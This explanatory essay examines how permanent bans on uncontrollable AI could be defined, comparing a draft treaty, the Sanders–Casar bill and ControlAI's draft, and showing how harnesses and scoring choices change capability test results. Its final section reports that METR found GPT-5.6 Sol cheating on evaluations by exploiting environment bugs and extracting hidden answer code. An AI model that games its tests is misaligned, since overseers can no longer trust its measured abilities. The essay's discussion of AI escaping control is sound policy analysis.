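# Defining Prohibited AI Capabilities Precisely Enough for Permanent Enforcement

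## What a permanent ban has to specify

A permanent ban on a technology is meant to hold indefinitely, without expecting a later legislature to revise it. Some writers on humanity's long-term future propose such bans for a few technologies that could end or cripple civilisation, chiefly AI that nobody can control and easy means of mass killing. They usually assign enforcement to a state, an international agency or an AI system with few other duties. People would stay free to do anything the ban doesn't cover. The arrangement therefore depends on defining what the ban covers in words that still separate the forbidden from the permitted after the technology has changed.

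### The narrow permanent enforcer

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a superintelligent machine that stays almost undetectable in daily life and acts only as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as basic security. Bostrom thought a singleton might be perpetually stable once formed. He also recognized that if it turned out badly, no rival state would remain to overtake it, invade it or offer a better example.

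*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If the urn holds a black ball, a world with ordinary policing and weak global coordination will almost certainly suffer devastation once somebody draws it. Preventing this would require the ability to suppress, with extreme reliability, activities that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, and to resolve international disputes where failure would mean devastation. It would not require making states cooperate on everything else. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn does hold a black ball, and whether these powers would do more harm than the danger they are meant to prevent.

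Recent proposals give the job of enforcement to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry an AI that enforces a short universal code: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. Another essay, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes an AI that stops invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival ASIs it cannot trust.

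The Forethought paper calls the narrowness of the remit a crux and says its authors would probably oppose their own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the code. It expects such guarantees to come from provably secure AI systems with "precisely specified remits". Securing the system and specifying its remit are separate problems, though, because a proof that a system obeys its remit, if engineers ever produce one, would not help show whether the remit describes the right things.

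Vague wording creates another problem when the enforcer is very capable. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that if an authority outperforms every human institution at every task, there will be constant pressure to widen its mandate, because there is a case for handing it each new problem. He asks for explicit boundaries that a court could apply. Bostrom, in an early note, is less worried, since a machine singleton need not share the tendency of bureaucracies to expand their own powers. Both can be right, because people can still push work onto an enforcer that doesn't seek power. If its mandate is vague, they can do this by interpreting it broadly, without amending it.

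### Why permanence makes drafting harder

Ordinary law survives bad definitions because people revise them. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers", initially defined by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so fast that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. The literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* treats this as a case of "governance misspecification", in which a law targets a proxy for its real goal and the proxy then stops tracking that goal. The export controls still grew steadily less effective, but the updates kept any one wrong threshold from staying in force for long.

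A permanent ban cannot count on this. Its errors last, and people who want to evade it have unlimited time to look for them. Forethought describes the resulting dilemma. A broad code that is hard to revise could freeze moral progress and stifle new ideas. A thin code leaves gaps for rogue actors to exploit, and a code that is easy to amend lets them rewrite it to suit themselves.

Courts can also update ordinary law by reading old words in new ways, which can keep a text in force for centuries. An AI enforcer might prevent this too. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how decision-makers could align an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a constitution, store copies of the AGI in several places, and reload the original whenever they want to check that its successors still hold to its goals. The article compares this to conjuring up the ghosts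 of Madison and Hamilton and treating their reading of the US Constitution as decisive. This would stop interpretation from drifting, but it would not settle what the drafters meant about a technology they had never imagined. Even a perfectly faithful interpreter would have to judge how their purposes apply to it.

Few of these proposals are strictly permanent. The night-watchman essay allows the major powers to amend the AI's duties or retire it by consensus, but it says this should be difficult. That difficulty changes the drafter's task, because when every major power must agree to an amendment, one state that profits from a loophole can keep it open.

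### The parts of a prohibition

An enforcer can't apply the slogan "No uncontrollable AI" without answers to at least seven questions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a recent illustrative ban on ASI from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers all seven. It measures the size of a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Pre-training is the initial run on large datasets, and post-training is any training that follows.

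| Part | What the drafters must settle | Their answer in the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What the ban forbids | ASI, defined by its power to destroy humanity |
| Threshold | How much is too much | Any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or post-training above 10²³ |
| Mental element | What the actor must know or intend | Unauthorised development beyond the limits counts as aiming at ASI |
| Exceptions | Who may go ahead anyway | Carve-outs by two-thirds vote of an executive council, for instance for medical technology |
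| Evidence | What shows compliance or breach | Advance reports on runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, including the training code; inspections; monitoring of chips |
| Judge | Who decides | A new international agency with a 15-member council |
| Change | Who may alter the text, and how fast | The agency's head at once in urgent cases, for thirty days; after that the council must approve |

A ban on technology can take intent into account, as criminal law does when it distinguishes deliberate from accidental killing. The treaty mostly does not. A company that exceeds the limit to build a better translation tool breaks the treaty just as one trying to build a superintelligence does. Enforcers therefore do not have to prove what an engineer intended, but some people with innocent aims will be in violation.

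The parts also interact, so a precise number in one clause does not make the ban precise if another clause lets an official waive it. A number such as 10²⁴ is a *rule*, because its content is fixed in advance. The exceptions depend on what the agency's head deems safe, which is a *standard*, because it leaves the content to judgement in each case, as "unreasonable risk" does. Procedure also affects what the ban permits. When a state reports a training run, the run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days, although the agency may extend that period as often as it likes.

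The treaty is not formally permanent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* outlines a sister text that provides for a review conference every three years and lets a state withdraw on twelve months' notice. A drafter who removed those provisions would have to rely far more on the remaining ones.

Most of the difficulty lies in defining the object, which can be done in several ways. An *outcome definition* forbids whatever could cause a specified catastrophe. A *capability definition* forbids systems that tests show can do specified things. A *purpose definition* forbids an item or skill only when someone holds or uses it for specified ends. An *input threshold* limits the amount of something used to build a system, such as training computation. A *research ban* forbids work that leads towards the object, before the object exists. A *list* names forbidden items individually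 or describes a class by a feature its members share. Real drafts combine these methods. The treaty, for example, defines ASI by outcome, limits training by input, and also restricts research.

### Proxies and misfits

Nobody can directly measure whether a system "could destroy humanity", so drafters use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger. No proxy matches the danger exactly, so the same ban can catch harmless things (*over-inclusion*) and miss harmful ones (*under-inclusion*). For example, a limit on training computation might stop a harmless weather model and let through a smaller model that designs pathogens.

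*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reports six requirements that the legal scholar Jonas Schuett sets for a good legal definition of AI. The definition should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. The review notes that such criteria may conflict. Precision and flexibility are hard to combine in a permanent ban, because the usual way to have both is to write a precise definition now and replace it later.

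Misfit is worst when the dangerous thing is made of ordinary things. *Dual use* means that the same knowledge, item or skill serves both lawful and harmful ends. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, an extreme case, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by arranging a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery in a certain way. A government that tried to eliminate glass, metal or sources of current would have to dismantle much of civilisation. If it closed the physics departments, students would still work out the secret.

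The law could also forbid only the arrangement. That definition would fit the danger exactly, but it would be a disaster because anyone who read the law would learn how to build the bomb. Bostrom makes a related point that a government banning nuclear physics could not publish its reason in any detail without spreading the danger. The ban would also be hard to enforce, since someone carrying a window pane and a torch battery is probably doing repairs. Bostrom raises this problem about surveillance of dangerous acts in general, asking whether they can "be distinguished from behavior that we don't want to prohibit."

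### Vagueness, open texture and obsolescence

Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap never stops it from being a heap. Repeating that step 9,999 times leaves a single grain, which must then also be a heap. This is the paradox of the heap, and it arises for any word that depends on a quantity but has no cut-off. "Dangerous" and "large-scale" are such words, because removing one operation from a training run never turns a dangerous model into a safe one or a large-scale run into a small one. Philosophers call such words *vague*, meaning that they have borderline cases where neither "yes" nor "no" seems right.

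A drafter can avoid the paradox by stipulating a threshold. Bostrom, for example, defines "civilizational devastation" as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade, or anything at least as bad. The threshold is arbitrary, since the deaths of 14.9 per cent would be hardly less of a calamity, but it makes the phrase usable.

Most legal words vary along many dimensions, whereas heaps vary along only one. In a 1958 talk, excerpted on Harvard's *legal theory* pages, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word must have "a core of settled meaning" and around it "a penumbra of debatable cases". No single number would sort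 his examples, since an aeroplane is bigger and faster than a car but less obviously a "vehicle" for the purposes of a park.

Hart thought this unavoidable. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, he wrote that law has to refer to classes of people, acts and things because it cannot give each person separate directions. He called the result *open texture*, an idea Bix (1991) traces to the philosophers Friedrich Waismann and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Open texture is best understood as the possibility of vagueness. A word that has no doubtful cases today may have one tomorrow. If a town council had ruled on bicycles and roller skates, item by item, in 1958, its rulings would still not have covered electric scooters.

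Hart's opponent Lon Fuller thought the difficulty went deeper, and insisted that the language of a rule could never, by itself, determine a legal outcome. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his counterexample, a military truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet nobody who wrote the rule wanted to keep it out. The example seems to prove less than Fuller claimed, because the rule does give a clear answer about the truck, though a foolish one. A permanent enforcer still has a problem whether it follows the words and removes the memorial, or follows the purpose and gains the power to decide what that purpose was.

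A ban can also fail through *obsolescence*, when its wording stays precise but no longer matches the danger. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and its drafters forbade placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. Proper names are about as precise as language gets, but they can become obsolete too. The night-watchman essay warns against writing the United States and China into the conditions for amendment, since neither may be an important power in a hundred years.

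The two failures need different remedies. Somebody has to decide the borderline cases under a vague term, while an obsolete term needs its line moved even though nobody disputes where the line is. Vagueness also produces arguments, so people notice it. An obsolete ban may produce none, because every case is easy to decide even though the decisions no longer prevent the harm. The standard remedy for vagueness is to substitute a number, but numbers go out of date. If better methods halved the computation needed for some dangerous ability every year, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start would take about 10²¹ after ten years. A limit of 10²⁴ would still be clear, but developers could build models with that ability while staying well below it.

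### A biology model as a test case

The developer of a hypothetical biology model used 5 × 10²³ FLOP for pre-training and 5 × 10²² for post-training. The developer has connected the model to tools that plan laboratory work and runs 1,000 cooperating copies of it. The system is useful for designing vaccines and possibly weapons.

This is a fairly ordinary case, and neither "uncontrollable AI" nor "means of mass killing" clearly covers or excludes it. The computing figures are exact, but they describe only the training of one model, not the tools or the other 999 copies. Because the system only "possibly" has a weapons skill, somebody has to decide how hard to look for one and what to conclude if the search finds nothing. The vaccine work may require the same knowledge a weapon-maker would want. Before reaching a verdict, an enforcer also has to know whether it is judging the model, the model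 with its laboratory tools, or the thousand copies working together.

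## Defining forbidden AI by the catastrophe it could cause

An outcome definition is attractive for a permanent ban because it describes the danger directly instead of relying on a proxy that could stop tracking it. A law that forbids any AI that could destroy humanity would still cover a future system that needed a thousandth of today's computation or worked by a method nobody has yet thought of. But such a law is hard to apply, because an inspector has to decide whether a particular system could do something that no system has ever done.

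Three recent texts define ASI at least partly in this way, and none of them is in force. The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website is illustrative and has no signatories. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass Congress, which Republicans then controlled. After Democrats won both chambers in November, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) reported that the Senate and House versions were still in committee. The sponsors call their ban permanent, although Congress could repeal it like any other statute.

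The British text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is a draft by the campaign group ControlAI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connected the bills in the two countries to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control.

### Three definitions of superintelligence

*Article II* of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty defines ASI as any AI with "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The sponsors' press release for the American bill, reprinted in the *Orlando Advocate* as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes ASI as an AI that either "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

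Section 3 of ControlAI's draft covers an AI system that can gravely harm British national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The section doesn't compare the system to human intelligence.

| | Draft treaty | Sanders–Casar bill | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with humans | Superhuman enough to carry out the harm | Better than humans in most domains | None |
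| Harm the system could cause | Destruction of humanity | Destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Serious damage to UK security by defeating state authorities |
| How the conditions combine | Both needed | Either is enough | Only the harm counts |
| Conduct forbidden | Developing, deploying, or seeking to do either | Developing or deploying | Developing or facilitating development, deploying, operating |

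A system that could paralyse the British police and intelligence services for a month might well be an ASI under ControlAI's draft, but it would fall far short of the treaty's definition. The "or" in the American definition also brings in systems that threaten nobody. An AI that outperformed people at most intellectual work would be forbidden even if it obeyed every instruction, because outperforming humans is enough by itself to meet the definition. An American bill of 2025 defined ASI more narrowly. As Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises it, an ASI had to operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed humans across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. That bill used the definition to decide what a government testing programme should assess, so a mistake would have led to some wasted testing.

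All three outcome tests depend on what a system "could" or "can" do, but none sets a minimum probability of success. Suppose a system would have a one per cent chance of killing everyone if it tried. The expected death toll from an attempt would be about 80 million, which no regulator should accept. But the treaty's test requires that a system could "successfully execute" the destruction of humanity, which is an odd description of a system that would fail ninety-nine times in a hundred.

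Whether a model is forbidden also depends on facts outside the model. A model that could cripple the police through a flaw in their computer network might meet ControlAI's definition only until the police fixed the flaw. This is partly an advantage, because what the law forbids changes with the danger, without an amendment. But a developer can't work out a model's legal status by studying the model alone, and an inspector would need to know the state of the country's defences, some of which are secret.

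### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

The American sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary, covered systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". By 23 September, the press release used "exceeds" and "most domains" instead.

The word "match" matters because some people think AI already matches humans. Sanders announced the bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its model Astra. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, which generally means AI equal to human reasoning. If he was right, the early wording would have banned Astra as a superintelligence on the day of its release. Brockman was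 promoting a product, not reporting a measurement, but a prosecutor could still cite his remark as an admission. Under "exceeds", a system that only equals humans stays legal.

The change from "a broad range" to "most" also affects which systems are covered. If a court divided intellectual work into twenty domains, a system might be better than humans in six, equal in eight and worse in six. The early summary would cover this system because it matches or exceeds humans in fourteen domains, which is surely a broad range. The later wording would not, since the system exceeds humans in only six.

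However, the result depends on how the court divides up the work. If it splits each of the six domains where the system is better into three narrower ones, the system now exceeds humans in eighteen of thirty-two domains, a majority, even though it has not changed. The press release also does not specify which humans to use for comparison. A model can be better than the average person at tax law and worse than a tax lawyer. Human performance may eventually shift too, if people come to do most of their thinking with AI assistance and the court has to decide whether that assistance counts.

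The sponsors narrowed the part about catastrophe too. The early summary covered systems able to disempower humanity by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. "Undermining" could cover a system that is good at spreading false rumours about an election. The September release mentions only overthrowing. It also drops the phrase "can easily be modified", which had extended the ban to systems that did not yet have the forbidden ability.

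Another clause in the final version probably still covers much of present-day AI. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes the introduced bill, which also bans any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and any one of them would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy the system, even inside a company. One of the six is the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and existing chatbots can write a plausible lie when a user asks for one.

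The first characteristic on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason points out that the sponsors describe today's models in their press release as automating research and hacking into computers, which is also on the list. So by the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already built.

The argument is good but not conclusive. A press release is poor evidence of what a model can do, and a court might read "automate the process" of research as meaning the whole process, while present systems do only parts of it. Even so, although the sponsors narrowed the definition of superintelligence from "match" to "exceeds", that change would do little for a company whose model has one of the six traits, because whether the company may keep its model depends mostly on the list of traits.

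### Whether an outcome definition comes too late

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a September 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, objects to some advocates' proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. It argues that a rule defined only by a final outcome cannot be triggered until that outcome has occurred, and extinction would leave no one to enforce it. The post argues that the law should instead impose liability for risky conditions that come earlier. European data protection law, for example, lets regulators fine a company for inadequate security whether or not anyone has exploited it.

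A law against AI that could cause extinction can, in principle, apply before the AI has killed anyone, so the objection goes too far if taken literally. "Could destroy humanity" describes an ability, and a thing can have an ability before using it. Police can seize a bomb before it explodes, for example.

It would be hard to prove in advance that an AI could destroy humanity. People know that a glass is fragile because other glasses have broken, and they know what a bomb can do because other bombs have exploded, but there are no earlier human extinctions to learn from, and nobody can run the decisive test. Engineers could test some of the abilities involved, such as hacking or planning, but somebody would then have to judge whether an AI with those abilities could destroy humanity. Reasonable experts would disagree, perhaps until it was too late. The lawyer's conclusion therefore holds only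 in a weaker form, as a claim about what can be proved.

Another difficulty, clearest in ControlAI's definition, is that officials may identify a prohibited system too late to stop it. The definition describes an ASI by its power to defeat the police, the armed forces and the government, which would have to enforce the ban. Once a system met that definition, it would be able to stop them. The American bill similarly would have a new federal department supervise the destruction of systems that may be capable of overthrowing the federal government. A system might have this power only when connected to the internet, in which case officials could delete it while it was still isolated. But relying on that would be risky, so the ban has to take effect during development, before there is an ASI to examine.

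The lawyer's model is nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. On this view, AI law needs similar thresholds for precursor abilities, perhaps for an AI's ability to copy itself without help or acquire resources on a large scale. The comparison makes such thresholds look somewhat easier to set for AI than they are. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics that inspectors can rely on for decades, whereas the route to a dangerous AI ability changes with every improvement in methods.

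The lawyer's comparison with tax law is also in tension with the case for a precise definition. The lawyer warns in the post that companies will exploit a ban as multinationals exploit tax law, obeying the letter of the rules while avoiding perhaps 80 per cent of what they were meant to achieve. But tax law is full of precise thresholds, and their precision makes that sort of planning possible. Companies could plan around a precise AI threshold in the same way. It would help only if the drafters set it far enough below the danger that a company just within the limit was still safe, which would mean forbidding a good deal of harmless work.

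The 2026 drafts carry tougher penalties than the lawyer expected. The lawyer predicted in the post that a ban would follow the model of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits marketing or using certain systems but not developing them, and punishes breaches mainly with fines. The American bill and ControlAI's draft both forbid development. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison under the bill and up to life under ControlAI's draft.

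### Presuming the aim

Article I of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty forbids states from developing ASI or trying to develop it. Under Article II, enforcers do not have to prove what an engineer intended. They must assume that AI development aims at ASI if it exceeds the treaty's training limits and the new international agency has not explicitly authorised it. The article gives the developer no opportunity to prove otherwise.

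The presumption answers the objection about timing, because an inspector needs to know only the number of operations and whether a permit exists, and can find out both before the training run ends. But the decision doesn't depend on the words about destroying humanity, so the presumption would work just as well if the treaty defined ASI as "very dangerous AI" or left it undefined.

The definition matters only when the presumption doesn't apply. Article I forbids ASI "by any means", so a superintelligence trained with 10²³ FLOP would be illegal even though the run was below the limit. The enforcer would then have to show that the system could destroy humanity, and the presumption was meant to avoid the problems of proving that.

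Such cases should be rare at first. But if methods keep improving, developers will eventually be able to build dangerous systems below the limit, where the presumption doesn't apply. The treaty therefore allows the limits to change. With fixed limits, the presumption would still cover large projects that may be harmless, but it would miss more and more of the dangerous ones.

Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it. This broad wording doesn't fill the gap, because enforcers would still have to rely on the treaty's numerical limits. The clause continues "as described in this Treaty", and Article II leaves it to the later articles, which contain those limits, to make the dangerous activities concrete.

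### Reckless disregard

ControlAI's draft uses the criminal law's idea of recklessness, which usually means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. A person commits an offence by intentionally working to develop an ASI, or by acting with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one or helping others to do so. Either can be an offence even if no ASI is ever built.

1. There must have been a substantial risk that the person's activities could develop an ASI or facilitate its development. The draft presumes such a risk if the work led to a material improvement in a "precursor skill", one of a list of abilities that ministers treat as signs of approaching ASI.
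2. The person must have failed to consider the risk properly, or gone ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have stopped. Breaking the official precautions is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary, provided the breach has a material connection with the risk.

The court must also consider how foreseeable the risk was, whether the person ignored warnings or test results, and whether they took extra precautions. It cannot give credit for precautions meant to manage an ASI's dangers after it is built. For example, excellent server security would not count in a laboratory's favor if the laboratory had done nothing to avoid creating an ASI.

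ControlAI's draft thus lets prosecutors act early by relying on the improved skill and the broken precaution, without showing what an ASI is or how close the accused came to making one. But somebody still has to decide which improvements count as "material". Under the draft, this depends on whether a qualified expert would see "a meaningful increase" in the system's capacity. Ministers may set numerical thresholds, which count as evidence but are never conclusive. The draft therefore replaces a judgement about the destruction of state authority, which was too hard to make, with a more manageable one about a skill, made by a different person.

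Driving law combines specific rules with a general offence. Police can enforce a speed limit without proving that a driver endangered anyone, and they can still charge someone who weaves between lanes at a legal speed with dangerous driving. The definition of ASI could similarly serve as the general offence behind specific rules on AI. However, courts learned to recognise dangerous driving from a great many cases, and they would have no past cases of ASI to guide them.

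The definition indirectly limits other powers. Ministers may add a skill to the list only if greater proficiency in it is reasonably regarded as a sign of proximity to ASI. Anyone who thinks a minister has listed an irrelevant skill can therefore invoke section 3. A notice can suspend an activity only if the activity poses a material risk of contributing to an ASI.

The draft's emergency power doesn't require even this link, and it doesn't refer to ASI. The minister may order a developer to stop if a precursor skill is approaching a level that poses a material risk to national security, whether or not the developer has broken any rule. The order lasts up to six months, and the minister can renew it after a review and a statement to Parliament. This is probably the quickest way in the draft to stop a dangerous project.

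The American bill also punishes reckless violations, according to Reason. This compounds the uncertainty in the precursor clause, because a researcher might go to prison for recklessly producing a trait that could lead to a system that could overthrow a government. ControlAI's draft gives individuals a demanding defence. They must show that they did not intend to take part in prohibited work, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

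### The biology model under the three texts

The hypothetical biology model stays below both of the treaty's training limits. Its developer had to report the training run in advance, but failing to do so would not trigger the presumption, which applies only above the limits. The enforcer would therefore have to determine whether the thousand copies and their laboratory tools could destroy humanity. They almost certainly could not, even if they could design a pathogen that killed millions. A treaty meant to prevent extinction need not classify such a system as ASI, so anyone who also wants to ban means of mass killing will need another definition.

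The system doesn't meet the American bill's criterion of exceeding humans across most domains, because it is a specialist. Designing a weapon also falls well short of destroying or disempowering humanity, particularly if a person has to make and release it. The precursor clause could still prohibit the system, because Roll Call lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of biological weapons among the forbidden traits. The system would be illegal if it had that capacity, but the facts establish only that it "possibly" does.

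The outcome is least certain under ControlAI's definition. A severe epidemic would damage national security, but section 3 requires that the damage come from the system's capabilities to defeat the authorities. If half the police force were ill, a court might decide that the system had rendered the police ineffective, or that the drafters meant an AI that outwits the police. The developer could be liable either way, because the list of precursor skills includes designing biological weapons without meaningful human direction. If training had materially improved that ability, the draft would presume a substantial risk of ASI, and the developer's liability would then depend largely on the precautions taken. A company trying to make vaccines could therefore be charged with recklessly risking superintelligence even if nobody believed its system was superintelligent.

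## Defining forbidden AI by measured capability

A definition based on measured capability is easier to apply than one based on the destruction of humanity, because enforcers can run the relevant tests before any catastrophe. The idea dates back to at least 2023, when OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an international authority over any project above "a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold". The phrase doesn't specify which capability, or how much of it.

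To get from a danger to a verdict on a particular model, evaluators have to choose:

1. a threat model, meaning an account of how an AI could cause the harm;
2. tasks that call for the skills in the threat model;
3. the amount of *elicitation*, meaning how hard they try to draw out what the model can do;
4. a rule for scoring its attempts;
5. a cut-off between permitted and forbidden scores.

A different choice at any of these steps can reverse the verdict on a model that has not changed.

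### Threat models and tasks

The non-profit METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could automate AI research, or replicate itself and operate outside anyone's control. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on earlier models for both threats, but that finding doesn't show whether it could help design a virus. A ban meant to prevent epidemics would need other tests, and could forbid a model that a ban meant to prevent runaway AI would permit.

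The choice of test tasks matters even when everyone agrees on the threat. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes 25 public games and 110 harder private ones. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games, but its official score, which the organisers take from private games, was 7.8 per cent. A limit of 10 per cent would have prohibited Sol if it applied to the public score, but not if it applied to the official one.

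Tasks also become less reliable over time, because they or their answers may be in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination and built a replacement test from 20 flaws that had become known more recently. Astra still did far better than Sol, so changing the tasks did not change the conclusion in this case. But a permanent ban would need new tasks indefinitely, and it is hard to show that each new set is exactly as difficult as the last. If the difficulty changes, a limit of 60 per cent will correspond to a different level of capability, even though nobody has amended it.

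### How much help the model gets

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number taken by a typical successful human player. For each level the AI completes, the evaluators divide the human number by the AI's number and square the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1 per cent. Later levels carry more weight, unfinished levels earn nothing, and the final score is the average over all the games.

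Squaring the ratio of human to AI actions could change whether an AI is forbidden. An AI that takes 15 actions where a person takes 10 scores 44 per cent, but would score 67 per cent without the squaring. The designers squared the ratio to penalise wasteful play more heavily, which is sensible in a research benchmark but has nothing to do with how dangerous a model is.

The *harness* makes a much larger difference. This is the software that feeds a model its task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. With it, Astra's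 best score was 99.9 per cent, and it scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". A ban on models that score above 90 per cent would therefore forbid Astra if it were tested in the Provider Adapter harness but permit it if it were tested in the Standard one.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the effect is so large. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in harnesses that make its models look better,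 but ARC Prize's figures for Astra show the same effect.

People can easily mistake a change of harness for a change of model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent spread widely, including through the outlet's own coverage, although the two scores came from different harnesses. An enforcer who made this mistake would greatly overestimate how much the newer model had improved.

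ARC Prize now reports both results, because researchers may want to compare models on equal terms or see what a model can do with its maker's tools. Someone enforcing a ban should instead want to know the highest score anyone could get from a model, because people who want to misuse it will look for the best harness available.

Taken literally, however, "the highest score that anyone could get" would prohibit almost any model. The ARC-AGI-3 designers published a harness that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying human moves. In a less extreme case, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game with a harness that researchers had built, but scored 0 on another game with or without it. At some point the score reflects the skill of the people who wrote the harness. The definition therefore has to state how much help counts, but a better harness can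 make that statement obsolete, and a legal model could become illegal overnight because someone unconnected with it had published new software.

### Scoring a model that cheats

METR's main measure is the *50 per cent time horizon*. Its evaluators give a model software tasks and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so the evaluators fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the result does not measure how long the model can keep running. A model with a ten-hour horizon might take twenty minutes to finish a task that would take a skilled person ten hours.

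METR (2026) tried to measure Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results with them discarded and with them counted as successes. The last column of the table below applies a hypothetical ban on models with horizons above 40 hours.

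| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Permitted |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Forbidden |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range | Forbidden |

The ranking of models also changes. The 11.3-hour figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A figure of over 270 hours would be nearly seven working weeks.

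It isn't obvious whether a ban should count cheating on a capability test as a success or a failure. Stealing the answer to a programming task doesn't show that a model can program, so counting it as a success overstates that skill. But a model that breaks into its own test has shown some ability to get around human controls, which a ban on uncontrollable AI is supposed to prevent. Counting the attempt as a failure lowers the model's score for behaviour that should worry the enforcer. It would be better to record the cheating as evidence of a different skill, although the ban would then need a cut-off for that skill too.

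The 50 per cent success threshold is also a choice. It suits an employer deciding what work to delegate, but an attacker who can retry without limit may need only one success in fifty attempts.

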